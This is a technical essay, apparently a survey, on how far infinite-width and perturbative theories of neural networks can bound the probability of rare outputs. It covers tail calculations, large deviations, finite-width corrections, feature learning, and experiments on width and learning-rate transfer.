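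Higher orders of Wasserstein distance could give much tighter bounds. The chance of a gap above δ is also at most (W_p/δ)^p for any p. If W₈ = 1/√n, this bound is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² at width 10,000, again with δ = 0.3. If W₈ = 10/√n, it is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Agazzi and colleagues prove that a constant exists for every p but don't give its value, so we can't tell from their theorem which figure is closer to the truth.

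### A network with an exactly computable tail

An additive bound can be far larger than the actual error in the tail. A two-layer linear network is simple enough to show by how much. Its output at one input is

f = (a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ)/√n,

where the hidden values hᵢ and the output weights aᵢ are all independent standard Gaussian numbers. Given the hidden values, f is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance

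S = (h₁² + … + hₙ²)/n.

The limit has S = 1. At finite width, the probability that f exceeds 6 is the average, over S, of the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds 6/√S. Numerically, this gives:

| Width | Chance that the output exceeds 6 | Ratio to the Gaussian value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.02 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.03 |
| Infinite | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |

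The total variation distance for this network is about 0.35/n, or 0.0035 at width 100. The error in the tail probability at that width is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, more than 400,000 times smaller, but the Gaussian limit still underestimates the tail probability by a factor of almost nine. At width 3,000 the estimate is off by only about 10%, although a certificate based on total variation would need a width in the hundreds of millions.

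The extra probability comes from draws with an unusually large S. At width 100, S is at least 28% above its average in about 3% of draws, and an S of 1.28 makes an output above 6 about 58 times as likely as it is at the average S of 1. Draws with a small S reduce the probability, but they can't reduce it below zero, so they don't offset the increase. At width 1,000, an S 28% above average is more than six standard deviations above average and hardly ever occurs.

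The networks in this average differ greatly from one another. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with far more entries than the network has neurons. For fixed weights, the output is exactly Gaussian over inputs, with a variance close to the average of the aᵢ². At width 100, the typical network's output exceeds 6 slightly less often than the limit predicts, but a minority of networks with large output weights raises the average frequency to almost nine times that prediction.

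### Depth and width pull in opposite directions

Pleiss and Cunningham proved in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (2021) that a network's output is Gaussian only if the output's variance, given the hidden layer, doesn't depend on that layer. They also found that extra depth sharpens the peak of the output distribution and fattens its tails, while extra width makes it more Gaussian.

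In a linear network, each hidden layer multiplies the variance by its own random factor, an average of n squares like S. Greater width brings each factor closer to 1, but the product varies more in a deeper network because it has more factors. With ten hidden layers of width 1,000, an output above 6 is about ten times as likely as under the Gaussian limit, compared with 1.3 times for one hidden layer.

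ReLU networks behave in the same way, only more strongly. With the usual σ² = 2, each layer's factor has a variance of 5/n, compared with 2/n in the linear case. (Expansions in L/n give the size of such effects in general.)

### Exponential rates for rare events

Large deviation theory deals directly with events whose probability shrinks exponentially. A large deviation principle with speed n has the form

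P(Xₙ ∈ B) ≈ exp(−n × the smallest value of I on B),

where the rate function I is a cost per neuron, much like the reduced entropy of Vaintrob and Hänni. The symbol ≈ means only that the logarithms of the two sides, divided by n, agree in the limit.

Vogel (2024), in *Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU activation*, stated a large deviation principle for deep Gaussian networks at finitely many inputs. Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization*, filled a gap in his argument and extended the principle to the whole output function on a bounded, closed set of inputs. Their theorem requires a fixed depth, Gaussian weights, hidden widths that grow at least in proportion to n, and Lipschitz activations, which include ReLU. Because it covers the whole function, it also gives an exponential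 rate for the maximum output over that set. *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* (2026) covers convolutional networks.

ReLU is close to the limit of what the method can handle. If φ grows faster than linearly, a single neuron with an extreme preactivation can produce a large output. For example, if φ(h) = h², one neuron can add n to the sum of φ² with probability roughly e^(−√n/2), which is far larger than any probability exponentially small in n.

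The principle applies to the output divided by √n. Typical outputs are about one in size, so it describes outputs of size c√n for a fixed c, such as an output of 100 at width 10,000. In the two-layer linear network, there are two ways to share the work of producing such an output. The hidden layer can raise the variance to g, and the output weights can do the rest. The total cost per neuron is

(g − 1 − ln g)/2 + c²/(2g),

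and I(c) is its smallest value over g. For c = 1 the cheapest choice is g = 1.62, with a total cost of 0.38. The Gaussian limit keeps g at 1 and has a cost of 0.5. At width 100, an output above 10 is therefore roughly 200,000 times as likely as the Gaussian limit predicts. At width 1,000, the corresponding error for an output above 32 is a factor of about 10⁵⁵. So although width improves the Gaussian approximation at any fixed threshold, the approximation gets exponentially worse at a threshold that grows like √n.

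Extra layers make large outputs even more likely, because each layer can raise the variance a little. At c = 1, the negative log-probability per neuron falls from 0.38 with one hidden layer to 0.32 with two and 0.17 with ten.

These theorems have two drawbacks as the basis for a guarantee. A danger threshold usually stays fixed as width grows. The principle also omits any factor that grows more slowly than exponentially in n. It would still hold if every rare event were e^(√n) times as likely, which is a factor of about 10⁴³ at width 10,000.

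### Between ordinary and extreme outputs

Moderate deviation results cover outputs that grow with width but more slowly than √n. Three of the researchers who proved the 2026 theorem had earlier published such results, along with a large deviation principle for bounded activations. In this range, the exponent is Gaussian to leading order, so with a limiting variance of 1, the logarithm of the probability of exceeding x is close to −x²/2.

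Moderate deviations therefore help to show how far out the Gaussian limit remains a reasonable guide, but a nearly correct exponent can still give a poor probability. For the linear network at width 10,000 and a threshold of 20, the Gaussian exponent is −200 and the true one is about −196. The exponent is off by only 2%, but the true probability is about 44 times the Gaussian one.

The leading correction to the exponent in this example is x⁴/(4n). The relative error therefore vanishes only if x grows more slowly than the fourth root of the width, which is 10 at width 10,000. For one hidden layer, a classical theorem by Cramér controls the relative error more generally, because the output is a sum of independent terms with light enough tails. In deeper networks the terms depend on one another through the earlier layers, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

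### Large deviations during training

Training makes large deviations harder to analyze because it makes each neuron's weights depend on the data and on the other neurons, in a way that changes from step to step. Hirsch and Willhalm studied large deviations for networks with one hidden layer trained by stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random batches). To Vogel, the problem seems tractable only at that depth. Macci and colleagues describe large deviations during training as a largely open problem and hope their methods for untrained networks will be a starting point.

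## Calculated corrections for finite width

Convergence theorems bound how far a finite network can be from its limit. Perturbation theory tries to calculate the difference. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book that grew out of research with Boris Hanin, write the distribution of a trained network's output as a series,

p(f) = p₀(f) + p₁(f)/n + p₂(f)/n² + …

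Here p₀ is the Gaussian distribution of the fixed-kernel limit. They calculate p₁ and drop the later terms.

### Three effects of depth over width

At finite width, the kernels vary between random draws of the weights, the outputs are no longer Gaussian, and the NTK changes during training. All three effects depend mainly on L/n, the ratio of depth to width.

A ReLU network with σ² = 2 shows why. Given its hidden layers, the output at one input is Gaussian, and its variance S is a product of L random factors, each with mean 1 and variance 5/n. If the limiting variance is 1, the average of S² is

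(1 + 5/n)^L ≈ e^(5L/n).

S is the network's value of the NNGP kernel at that input, and its standard deviation is about √(5L/n). *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) proves that the NTK behaves similarly. Its mean square divided by its squared mean equals e^(5L/n) up to constant factors. The NTK therefore stays random however large the network gets, if depth and width grow together.

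The same calculation gives the output's departure from a Gaussian. This network's output has a fourth moment of 3e^(5L/n), compared with 3 for a Gaussian with variance 1. The difference is the fourth cumulant, which is about 15L/n when L/n is small.

Hanin and Nica also calculate how much the NTK changes after one gradient step on one training example. If the input's entries are about one in size, the NTK changes on average by a fraction η(L²/n)e^(5L/n), up to constants. The NTK adds up contributions from L layers, so the learning rate η has to shrink like 1/L to keep the step from overshooting. With that learning rate, the fractional change is about L/n.

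OpenAI reported that GPT-3, its 2020 language model, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so L/n is about 0.0078. The ReLU formulas then give S a standard deviation of 20% and the output a fourth cumulant of 0.12. These figures indicate only the rough scale, because GPT-3 isn't a plain perceptron. It has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and Roberts and Yaida find that these let a network be deeper at the same width. Each of its attention heads also works in only 128 dimensions. Using that as the width would raise L/n to 0.75, and the perceptron calculation doesn't determine which width is the right one.

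Roberts and Yaida distinguish three regimes by the ratio of depth to width, L/n. As L/n goes to zero, the infinite-width limit describes the network well, but the network isn't deep in any meaningful sense. When L/n is small but not negligible, the first correction to the limit should be accurate. When L/n is much larger than one, networks vary so much from one random initialization to the next that no simple description works.

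### An endless chain of kernels

The equation for the output contains the NTK, so a theory of finite networks needs an equation for the NTK as well. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, derived one. With the loss averaged over N training examples,

dΘ(x, x′)/dt = −(1/N) Σᵢ Θ₃(x, x′, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Here Θ₃ is a kernel that takes three inputs. Its rate of change involves a kernel Θ₄ with four inputs, and so on without end.

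The chain is useful because the later kernels are small in wide networks. With one hidden layer, each neuron's term in the NTK changes at a rate of about 1/√n. The direction of the change depends on the random sign of the neuron's outgoing weight aᵢ, so most of the changes cancel in the average over neurons. The NTK therefore initially changes at a rate of only about 1/n. Huang and Yau proved that in deep networks with smooth φ the rate stays below about (1 + t)/n, up to logarithmic factors, for training times t that can grow with the width.

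Holding the p-th kernel constant and solving only the equations below it makes the system finite. Setting p = 2 recovers the fixed-kernel theory, and each increase of p by one multiplies the error by roughly t/√n.

The theorem covers training only up to a time of about √(λn/N), where n is the width, N is the number of training examples and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix. Reaching a low training loss takes a time of about N/λ, so the theorem covers a whole training run only if the width exceeds about (N/λ)³. For 50,000 examples, with λ and all constants equal to one, that is more than 10¹⁴ neurons per layer.

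### Corrections from diagrams

Even the first correction takes a lot of algebra. Describing an untrained network to order 1/n requires seven quantities, each with its own equation for how it changes from layer to layer, and describing training requires six more. Guillen, Misof and Gerken simplify this algebra with a method from particle physics in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2026).

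To calculate an average, Guillen and colleagues draw a point for each quantity in it and then draw every allowed graph that connects the points. Their rules assign each graph a power of 1/n and a formula. Adding the formulas for all graphs up to a chosen power gives the average to that order, and they proved that the rules work at every order.

They compared the first correction with averages over at least 100,000 random networks that used GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The corrected kernels agreed with the samples at widths of about 20 and above.

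They also proved that for ReLU networks, the average of Θ(x, x) exactly equals its infinite-width value at any width. But by Hanin and Nica's theorem, the kernels of individual networks vary around that average, and they vary widely when the networks are deep and narrow. The exact average is therefore of little use for predicting the kernel of a particular randomly drawn network, even before training.

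### Feature learning removes the constant kernel

At order 1/n, the hidden representations start to adapt to the data, and the trained network starts to depend on which learning algorithm produced it. Roberts and Yaida still derive the trained output in closed form, using derivatives of the network up to third order.

But the fixed-kernel theorems assume that the NTK doesn't change during training, and it has to change for the network to learn features. In the earlier solution, f₀(x) + A(x)(y − f₀(X)), the matrix A doesn't depend on the labels. Once the kernel changes in response to the errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, A does depend on them. The certificates against flipped labels then no longer describe the network exactly, because an attacker who flips a label also changes the kernel. Someone would have to bound the effect of that change on each certified prediction and subtract the bound from the prediction's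 margin.

The lower bound for parities also stops applying, since it holds only for kernels chosen before seeing the labels. But a small correction may still not be enough for the theory to describe how networks learn such functions. According to Vaintrob and Greenspan, correction terms work only where the Gaussian process already performs well, and even with them it still needs exponentially many examples on certain tasks.

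### How large are the missing terms?

A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a similar worry under a post by jylin04 recommending the book. The expansion is most accurate near the kernel limit, where networks learn few features, so the commenter thought the expansion made a system more predictable only in proportion to "how much I'm crippling its learning capabilities."

Yaida and Roberts replied that many practical networks, including GPT-3, perform well with a depth-to-width ratio of "like 0.01 or at most 0.1". The error from dropping the later terms is of order (L/n)², which for GPT-3 would be about 0.00006. They also argued that raising L/n indefinitely would not help, because it increases the differences between training runs as well as feature learning. They conceded that their methods can't handle networks scaled by μP, because features change too strongly in those networks.

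The reply is reasonable for typical outputs, but it doesn't settle the matter for rare ones. The two-layer linear network from the discussion of tails provides a test, because its exact probabilities are available. At width 100 it has L/n = 0.01, so the missing terms should be of order 0.0001. Relative to the Gaussian limit, the probabilities are:

| Estimate at width 100 | Output above 1 | Output above 6 |
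|---|---|---|
| Gaussian limit | 1 | 1 |
| With the 1/n term | 0.9924 | 4.0 |
| With the 1/n² term as well | 0.9924 | 7.3 |
| Exact | 0.9924 | 8.8 |

For outputs above 1, the first correction is almost perfect. For outputs above 6, it misses more than half of the probability. The series for that event is

1 + 305/n + 32,500/n² + …,

so at width 100 the second correction is larger than the first. "Of order (L/n)²" leaves out a coefficient, and the coefficient grows quickly with the threshold. For outputs above 10, the first correction multiplies the Gaussian probability by about 25, when the true factor is roughly 200,000.

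Adding more terms may not solve the problem, because the series does not always converge. *Perturbative Corrections for Approximate Inference in Gaussian Latent Variable Models* (2013) concludes that similar expansions around a Gaussian often diverge in other statistical models. The first few terms may therefore improve an estimate while later ones make it worse. *Viability of perturbative expansion for quantum field theories on neurons* (2025) finds that finite-width terms also restrict convergence in networks designed to simulate quantum fields.

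Even if the series in powers of 1/n converged, that wouldn't be enough for a guarantee. The function e^(−cn), with c positive, shrinks faster than any power of 1/n as the width n grows, so every coefficient in its expansion is zero. If a failure has a probability of this form, the series gives zero at every order, but at width 100 and c = 0.1 the actual probability would be about one in 22,000.

For a simpler model there is an explicit bound on what the first correction omits. Kim (2026), in *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, freezes the hidden layers and trains only the last one, with a penalty γ that discourages large weights. Let q be the size of the random fluctuation in the kernel matrix divided by γ. With labels of ±1, the omitted part of the average training error is at most the average of

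4q³ + 3q⁴ + 2q⁵ + q⁶.

This is about 0.004 if q is always 0.1, but 10 if q is 1, even though the training error can never exceed 1. So a wide network can still have a poor expansion if its penalty is small. Kim's bound also isn't uniform in depth or in the number of examples, and it covers an average error in a model that learns no features.

Predicting test error requires more information than predicting training error, because test error depends on how the kernel's fluctuations at training inputs vary together with those at test inputs. When Kim left out these joint terms, the prediction for test error failed, although the prediction for training error was unchanged.

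### Fluctuations around the feature-learning limit

*Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) expands around the feature-learning limit instead. The corrections are still in powers of 1/n, but the limit itself already allows the features to change by any amount.

The network's outputs and kernels at all training times can be collected into one list q. Because the starting weights are random, q has a probability density, which is proportional to e^(nS(q)), where n is the network's width and the function S is largest at the infinite-width values. As n grows, the density becomes a narrow peak around those values. The curvature of S at the peak gives the covariance of q, which is Σ/n, where the matrix Σ doesn't depend on n.

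The result separates two kinds of error in a network of width n. Bias is the difference between the infinite-width output and the average output of many finite networks, and it is of order 1/n. Variance measures how much individual networks scatter around their average, and it is also of order 1/n. Because variance is a squared quantity, a single network typically differs from the average by about 1/√n. With constants of one, a network of width 10,000 has a bias of 0.0001 and a typical deviation of 0.01. Averaging the outputs of many trained networks removes the deviation but not the bias.

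Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 1,000 two-layer networks of width 256 on a single example. The variance of the networks' outputs on that example rose at first, then fell to zero as they fitted the label. On a test input, the variance settled at a positive value, which was lower when the networks learned features more strongly. In linear networks of depth 4, stronger feature learning raised the peak variance of the training error. But the final kernels varied less relative to their average size, so strong feature learning brought them closer to the infinite-width description.

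This theory can supply the constant k missing from the earlier example, in which a danger score had a limit of 0.9 and a standard deviation of k/√n. But it doesn't establish the tail probability. Σ describes S only near its peak, and the distance from 0.9 to 1 stays fixed as the peak narrows. In a very wide network, the chance that the score reaches 1 depends on values of S away from the peak, which the first correction doesn't determine.

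The calculation is also far too large for realistic networks. With N examples and T training steps, the general case requires storing and inverting a matrix with about N⁴T⁴ entries, which is 10²⁴ when N and T are both 1,000. Bordelon and Pehlevan describe their derivation as meeting the standards of physics rather than formal proof.

### Training examples and width

A small L/n isn't enough for these expansions to work. Bordelon and Pehlevan studied two-layer linear networks with N orthogonal training inputs. Each example adds variance of order 1/n, so the total over the training set is about N/n, while the bias correction stays at order 1/n. The first correction fails once N becomes comparable to n. If the network sees fresh examples throughout training, the input dimension d takes the place of N.

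Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, raises a related objection to using the NTK for alignment. In practice there are many data points relative to the width, and taking many gradient steps is valuable even from a careful starting point. He therefore thinks that real training involves long optimisation paths that the kernel simplification leaves out. jylin04 points out that Roberts and Yaida's formula includes a sum over many gradient steps, which answers part of the objection but doesn't address the number of data points relative to the width.

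For language models the ratio is very large. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, which is 24 million for each unit of width. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent examples, but even counting each block of 2,048 tokens as one example gives a ratio of about 12,000. GPT-3's small L/n therefore doesn't show that a first correction would describe it accurately.

A calculation by Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, helps to explain why the amount of data matters. They let N and n grow together at a fixed ratio, for a Bayesian network with one hidden layer and the output scale 1/√n. Let K(xᵢ, xⱼ) be the average product of a hidden neuron's activations at two training inputs before training. If the network has to fit the labels exactly, training changes this average to

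(1 − 1/n)K(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (c/n)yᵢyⱼ,

where c depends on the data.

Each entry changes by only about 1/n, but the changes align with the labels. For labels of ±1, the matrix with entries yᵢyⱼ has an eigenvalue of N, so the total change along the label direction is cN/n. At width 10,000 with c = 1, this is 0.0001 for one example and 1 for 10,000 examples. Corti and colleagues show that the distance between the two classes' hidden representations then differs from its infinite-width value, and that the incoming weights become correlated with one another.

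### Rescaling and reshaping a kernel

These changes barely affect the predictions of Corti and colleagues' network. The network predicts like a Gaussian process whose kernel is the original NNGP kernel multiplied by a single number Q, which depends on the training data and labels.

When the network fits the labels exactly, rescaling the kernel by Q leaves the mean prediction unchanged and multiplies the variance by Q. This can greatly change the probability of a rare event. In the earlier example of a threshold five standard deviations above the mean, Q = 1.56 would make a dangerous output 110 times as likely. But the mean prediction is still a combination of the same N functions, so the network needs just as many examples to learn a parity.

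Other theories let the kernel change shape, which makes some functions easier to learn than others. A simple case is

K(x, x′) + a·g(x)g(x′),

where g is a feature that helps to predict the labels and a is the strength that training gives it. Inputs with similar values of g now count as more alike, so the network needs fewer examples to learn functions related to g. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, derive both the rescaling and the reshaping theory and show how they are connected. The equations determine the kernel and the predictions together, without assuming that the change is small.

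Reshaping one layer's kernel can have larger effects in later layers. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel argue in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) that if one layer amplifies a feature g by a factor D, the next layer's kernel amplifies g^m by about D^m. Amplifying g tenfold would therefore amplify its cube about a thousandfold. A correction that looks harmless in one layer's kernel can thus make a complicated function of g much easier to learn.

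Helias and colleagues note that their methods concern average cases and assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. So even a theory that reshapes the kernel correctly doesn't yet cover a model's behavior on inputs unlike its training data.

### Neurons that specialise

Some forms of feature learning don't start as a small change to a kernel. Rubin and colleagues compare three patterns for the neurons in a layer. The neurons can stay as random as they were before training, they can remain Gaussian with a reshaped kernel, or a few of them can specialise, each settling close to one feature.

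To predict which pattern appears, they estimate, for each pattern, the probability that a random network would match the target by using it. This is close to the idea behind reduced entropy. The number of training examples needed is roughly proportional to the negative logarithm of the highest of these probabilities.

Suppose the target is a cubic function of a single direction among d input dimensions. Without feature learning, the cost is about d³. If M of a layer's n neurons specialise on the right direction, each costs about d, and producing a large enough output from so few neurons costs about n/M. The total is

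Md + n/M,

which is smallest at M = √(n/d). For d = 100 and n = 10,000, ten neurons specialise and the total cost is about 2,000, compared with a million for the layer without feature learning. In experiments with one hidden layer, the number of specialised neurons did grow like √(n/d). For two-layer ReLU networks learning a parity, Rubin and colleagues predict that the number stays finite however wide the network is.

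Neurons can also specialise suddenly. In earlier work that Rubin and colleagues cite, adding training data made neurons jump from random values to a specialised pattern in a first-order phase transition, like water freezing. An expansion around the unspecialised network describes small departures from it, so its first few terms miss a separate solution that takes over once there is enough data.

Changing the width can also change the mechanism. With two hidden layers of widths n₁ and n₂, specialisation carries a penalty of about (n₁n₂d)^(1/3) in the first layer and √(n₂d) in the second. If the constants are one, the second penalty becomes smaller when n₁ exceeds √(n₂d), which is 1,000 neurons for n₂ = 10,000 and d = 100. Rubin and colleagues saw this switch when they widened only the first layer, so a trend measured in narrower networks would not have continued past it.

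Their method is a heuristic for how quantities scale. It doesn't give precise probabilities, and it leaves out interactions between several features. But it shows why small changes in a layer's average statistics are weak evidence of safety. In the example with ten specialised neurons, only 0.1% of the layer has changed its role, yet those neurons account for the whole function the network has learned.

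## Experiments that compare real widths with the limit

Researchers have tested infinite-width theory by training networks at several widths and checking whether their behaviour approaches a limit. Loss, accuracy and typical outputs often agree well with the limit. It is less clear whether rare failures do, because almost every experiment on trained networks has measured averages.

### Tests of the fixed-kernel prediction

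*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020), one of the best-known tests of the fixed-kernel limit, compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with exact NNGP and NTK predictions. The standard fully connected network had three layers of width 2,048, and the convolutional networks had eight layers with 512 channels each. Training used squared loss and a small learning rate, as the theory requires.

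The infinitely wide fully connected network was more accurate than the finite one. Averaging the outputs of several finite networks closed the gap, so most of it came from random variation between training runs. But for convolutional networks that average their features over all positions in the image, the finite networks did better than the infinitely wide ones, and averaging several finite networks increased their lead.

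Larger learning rates and weight decay, both ordinary training practices, also made finite networks behave differently from the kernel prediction, even at large widths. For convolutional networks without the averaging step, weight decay combined with early stopping raised accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points, enough to exceed the kernels' accuracy.

These comparisons measured average accuracy and squared error. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a failure that occurred on none of them could still have a rate of 0.03%.

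*Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also measures the spread of the loss across training runs. On three datasets, the mean loss and its relative spread were similar for finite and infinitely wide perceptrons. This is some evidence about variation between networks, but the standard deviation of the average loss doesn't determine how often a single network fails.

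Finite networks agree less well with the infinite-width limit when the number of training examples is comparable to the width. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that they can then generalise very differently from the NNGP prediction. For perceptrons, most of the difference is in the variance of the predictions, as with the rescaled kernel of Corti and colleagues. In convolutional networks, the mean predictions can also change substantially.

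Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested an assumption behind the kernel theory. A theorem about natural gradient descent, a fast optimiser, requires the network's gradients to stay nearly constant within a certain distance of the starting weights. Wenger and colleagues moved the weights that far in random directions and measured how much the gradients changed, on a scale where the theorem allows at most 1/2.

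The change in a two-layer ReLU network trained on only 16 examples exceeded 1/2 even at width 10 million. The theory predicts that the change shrinks with width n like n^(−1/6), so making it ten times smaller takes a million times the width. In a ten-layer convolutional network (WideResNet) trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the change was many orders of magnitude too large at every width tested, and adding data made it larger.

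A guarantee that relies on the condition would therefore not apply to these networks. Their predictions may still have been close to the kernel's, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and training doesn't move in a random direction. Wenger and colleagues tested only the kernel scaling, so their results aren't evidence against μP.

### Does the optimiser explain the gap?

The usual explanation for the kernels' weaker performance is that they can't learn features. Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that weak optimisers are at least partly to blame. An infinitely wide layer with random weights already contains neurons close to every possible feature, so the output layer can simply give more weight to the useful ones. In symbols, the output is

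f(x) = ∫ ρ(ω) g(x; ω) M(ω) dω,

where ρ is the density of neurons with weights ω, g is such a neuron's activation and M is its output weight. Only the product ρM matters. Any small change that training makes to ρ could therefore be made in M instead, with the neurons frozen.

Sernau then points out that standard NTKs imitate plain gradient descent, while most successful networks are trained with Adam, an optimiser with momentum and adaptive step sizes. He derives a kernel method with updates similar to Adam's and tests it in a six-layer transformer with embeddings of width 512, trained on web text for 40,000 steps. He replaces the transformer's perceptron layers with alternatives and compares the final loss at several widths. The standard NTK does worse than a perceptron whose first layer is frozen, even though neither can learn features in that layer. The Adam-like kernel closely matches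 that perceptron.

So the optimiser mattered in this experiment. But matching a frozen perceptron isn't the same as matching one that learns features, and Sernau leaves that test at very large widths to future work. He also calls the experiments "cursory".

The parity example raises a stronger objection. Sernau's Adam-like predictor is still a sum of the fixed functions Θ(x, xᵢ), and the optimiser changes only their weights. The lower bound for fixed kernels therefore also applies to it, and learning a parity of ten positions out of 100 still takes trillions of examples. The frozen layer can represent the right function, but training the output layer on a limited set of examples doesn't pick out the right features from the infinitely many available.

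An earlier experiment also suggests that the optimiser isn't the whole explanation. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) used the same optimisation setup for finite networks, their own NTKs and the infinite-width NTK, and the finite networks performed far better than their own NTKs. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* is closer to Sernau's position and proposes a way to recover features in the lazy limit by adding up changes that are negligible in any single neuron.

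### Consistency across widths under μP

Feature-learning limits have done better in experiments. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained image classifiers and transformers of many widths under μP. They didn't calculate the infinite-width limit, but used the widest network they trained as a substitute. The loss curves became nearly independent of width at widths that people actually use:

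| Task | Network | Width close to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, one pass through five million images | ResNet | 128 |
| ImageNet, four passes | ResNet | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, one pass through the text | Transformer | About 4,000 |

Vyas and colleagues also compared individual predictions. For a given test image or hidden word, the correct answer's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) followed nearly the same path through training in all the wide networks. Across the whole test set, the root-mean-square difference from the widest network shrank steadily with width. Hidden representations and attention patterns also converged.

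Agreement with the infinite-width limit got worse with longer training on the harder tasks. Narrow networks fell behind first, and the width needed to stay close to the limit kept increasing. Averaging many narrow networks did not make them as good as a single wide one, so random variation was not the main cause of the gap.

Late in training, the gap between the loss and its infinite-width limit shrank as a power of the width. The exponent varied between tasks and differed clearly from 1, the value that first-order corrections predict, so the calculated 1/n terms don't describe these networks at that stage. When the networks saw the same data many times, their test losses converged, but their training losses still differed at the largest widths.

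The amount of data could matter even more for language models. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) notes that the limit with a fixed amount of data describes wide convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 well, but overestimates performance when the dataset is large relative to the model.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) measured how much perceptrons forget an earlier task while learning a new one, and compared the results with a simulated infinite-width limit. Wider networks forgot less when feature learning was weak but more when it was strong.

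None of these results establishes a tail probability. The root-mean-square comparison comes closest because it covers every test input, but the root-mean-square difference can be small even when a few inputs have large differences. For example, it can be 0.1 when one input in 10,000 has a logit that is off by 10, which can change the odds of an answer by a factor of about 22,000.

*The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) compares trained residual networks with their infinite limit and finds errors close to the predicted size. But in events with a probability below e^(−M), where M is the hidden width, the errors can grow exponentially from layer to layer. At M = 100 that probability is less than 10⁻⁴³, far too small for such an event to be observed in practice. The paper nevertheless suggests that these events make it impossible to bound the average error without stronger limits on the updates.

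### Equal loss, different rare outputs

Two models can have the same average loss to three decimal places and still produce a rare output at very different rates. Suppose two language models have an average cross-entropy loss of 2.500 on ordinary text, in which a certain harmful token is never the right continuation. Model A gives that token a probability of one in a billion per query, and model B gives it one in 100,000.

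Model B moves a total probability of 0.00001 from the other tokens to the harmful token. If it takes the same fraction from each, its loss is about 2.50001, compared with 2.50000 for model A. Over a billion queries, model A produces the harmful token about once and model B about 10,000 times.

The failures could also be concentrated on a few inputs. Suppose a third model, C, behaves like model A except on one query in 100,000, where it gives the harmful token a probability of 99.99%. The correct token's probability on those queries falls by a factor of 10,000, which adds about 9.2 to the loss there. This adds only 0.00009 to the average loss over all queries, which still rounds to 2.500.

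A calculation in *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives a much more extreme case. A layer computes whether both features are present for every pair among about a trillion features. The expected fraction of wrong outputs is 7.1 × 10⁻²², but the layer has so many outputs that at least one is wrong on 85% of draws.

### Learning rates that carry over between widths

The most widely used prediction of the feature-learning limit is that the best learning rate stays nearly the same as width grows. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof, for deep linear networks with squared loss where only the hidden matrices are trained, on a fixed dataset. For any fixed number of training steps, the best learning rate under μP converges to a positive constant as the width n grows. After one step, its distance from that constant is of order 1/√n. Under standard scaling,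 the best learning rate shrinks towards zero.

Small errors in the learning rate raise the loss only slightly, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. If the curvature is about one, an error of 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.00005. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) compares the extra loss from not retuning with the difference in loss between a finite network and its limit. Transfer is "fast" when the extra loss is small by comparison. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) extends the analysis to training runs that get longer as the networks get wider.

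For transformers, the evidence is experimental. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) trained GPT-style models at widths from 128 to 2,048 on educational web text, for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each. Standard scaling and μP differ in four ways for these models, and they tried all 16 combinations.

Nearly all of μP's advantage came from the learning rate of the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. This layer needs a learning rate that doesn't shrink with width. With that change, standard scaling transferred about as well as μP. The experiment used only one random seed per configuration, so it gives no estimate of variation between runs.

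Weight decay also affects how well the learning rate transfers across widths. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) trained LLaMA-style models up to width 2,048 on 20 billion tokens. Under μP, the learning rate transferred well only when the strength of weight decay didn't depend on the learning rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that, without adjusted weight decay, μP helps mainly early in training.

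*DistP* (2026) finds that learning rates transfer across width when several workers train separately and then average their weights. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) applies the idea to models that combine transformers with state-space models, and cites Hayou's theorem for linear networks as the first formal proof of transfer.

All of this evidence concerns the learning rate that minimises average loss. Models A, B and C could have the same best learning rate despite their different failure rates.

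### Feature learning under standard scaling

Many developers don't use μP, but start with weights of the usual size and tune a single learning rate for each model. By the earlier single-step calculation, that rate has to shrink like 1/n, which would stop the hidden features from moving in wide networks. In practice, the best learning rates shrink more slowly, and the networks do learn features.

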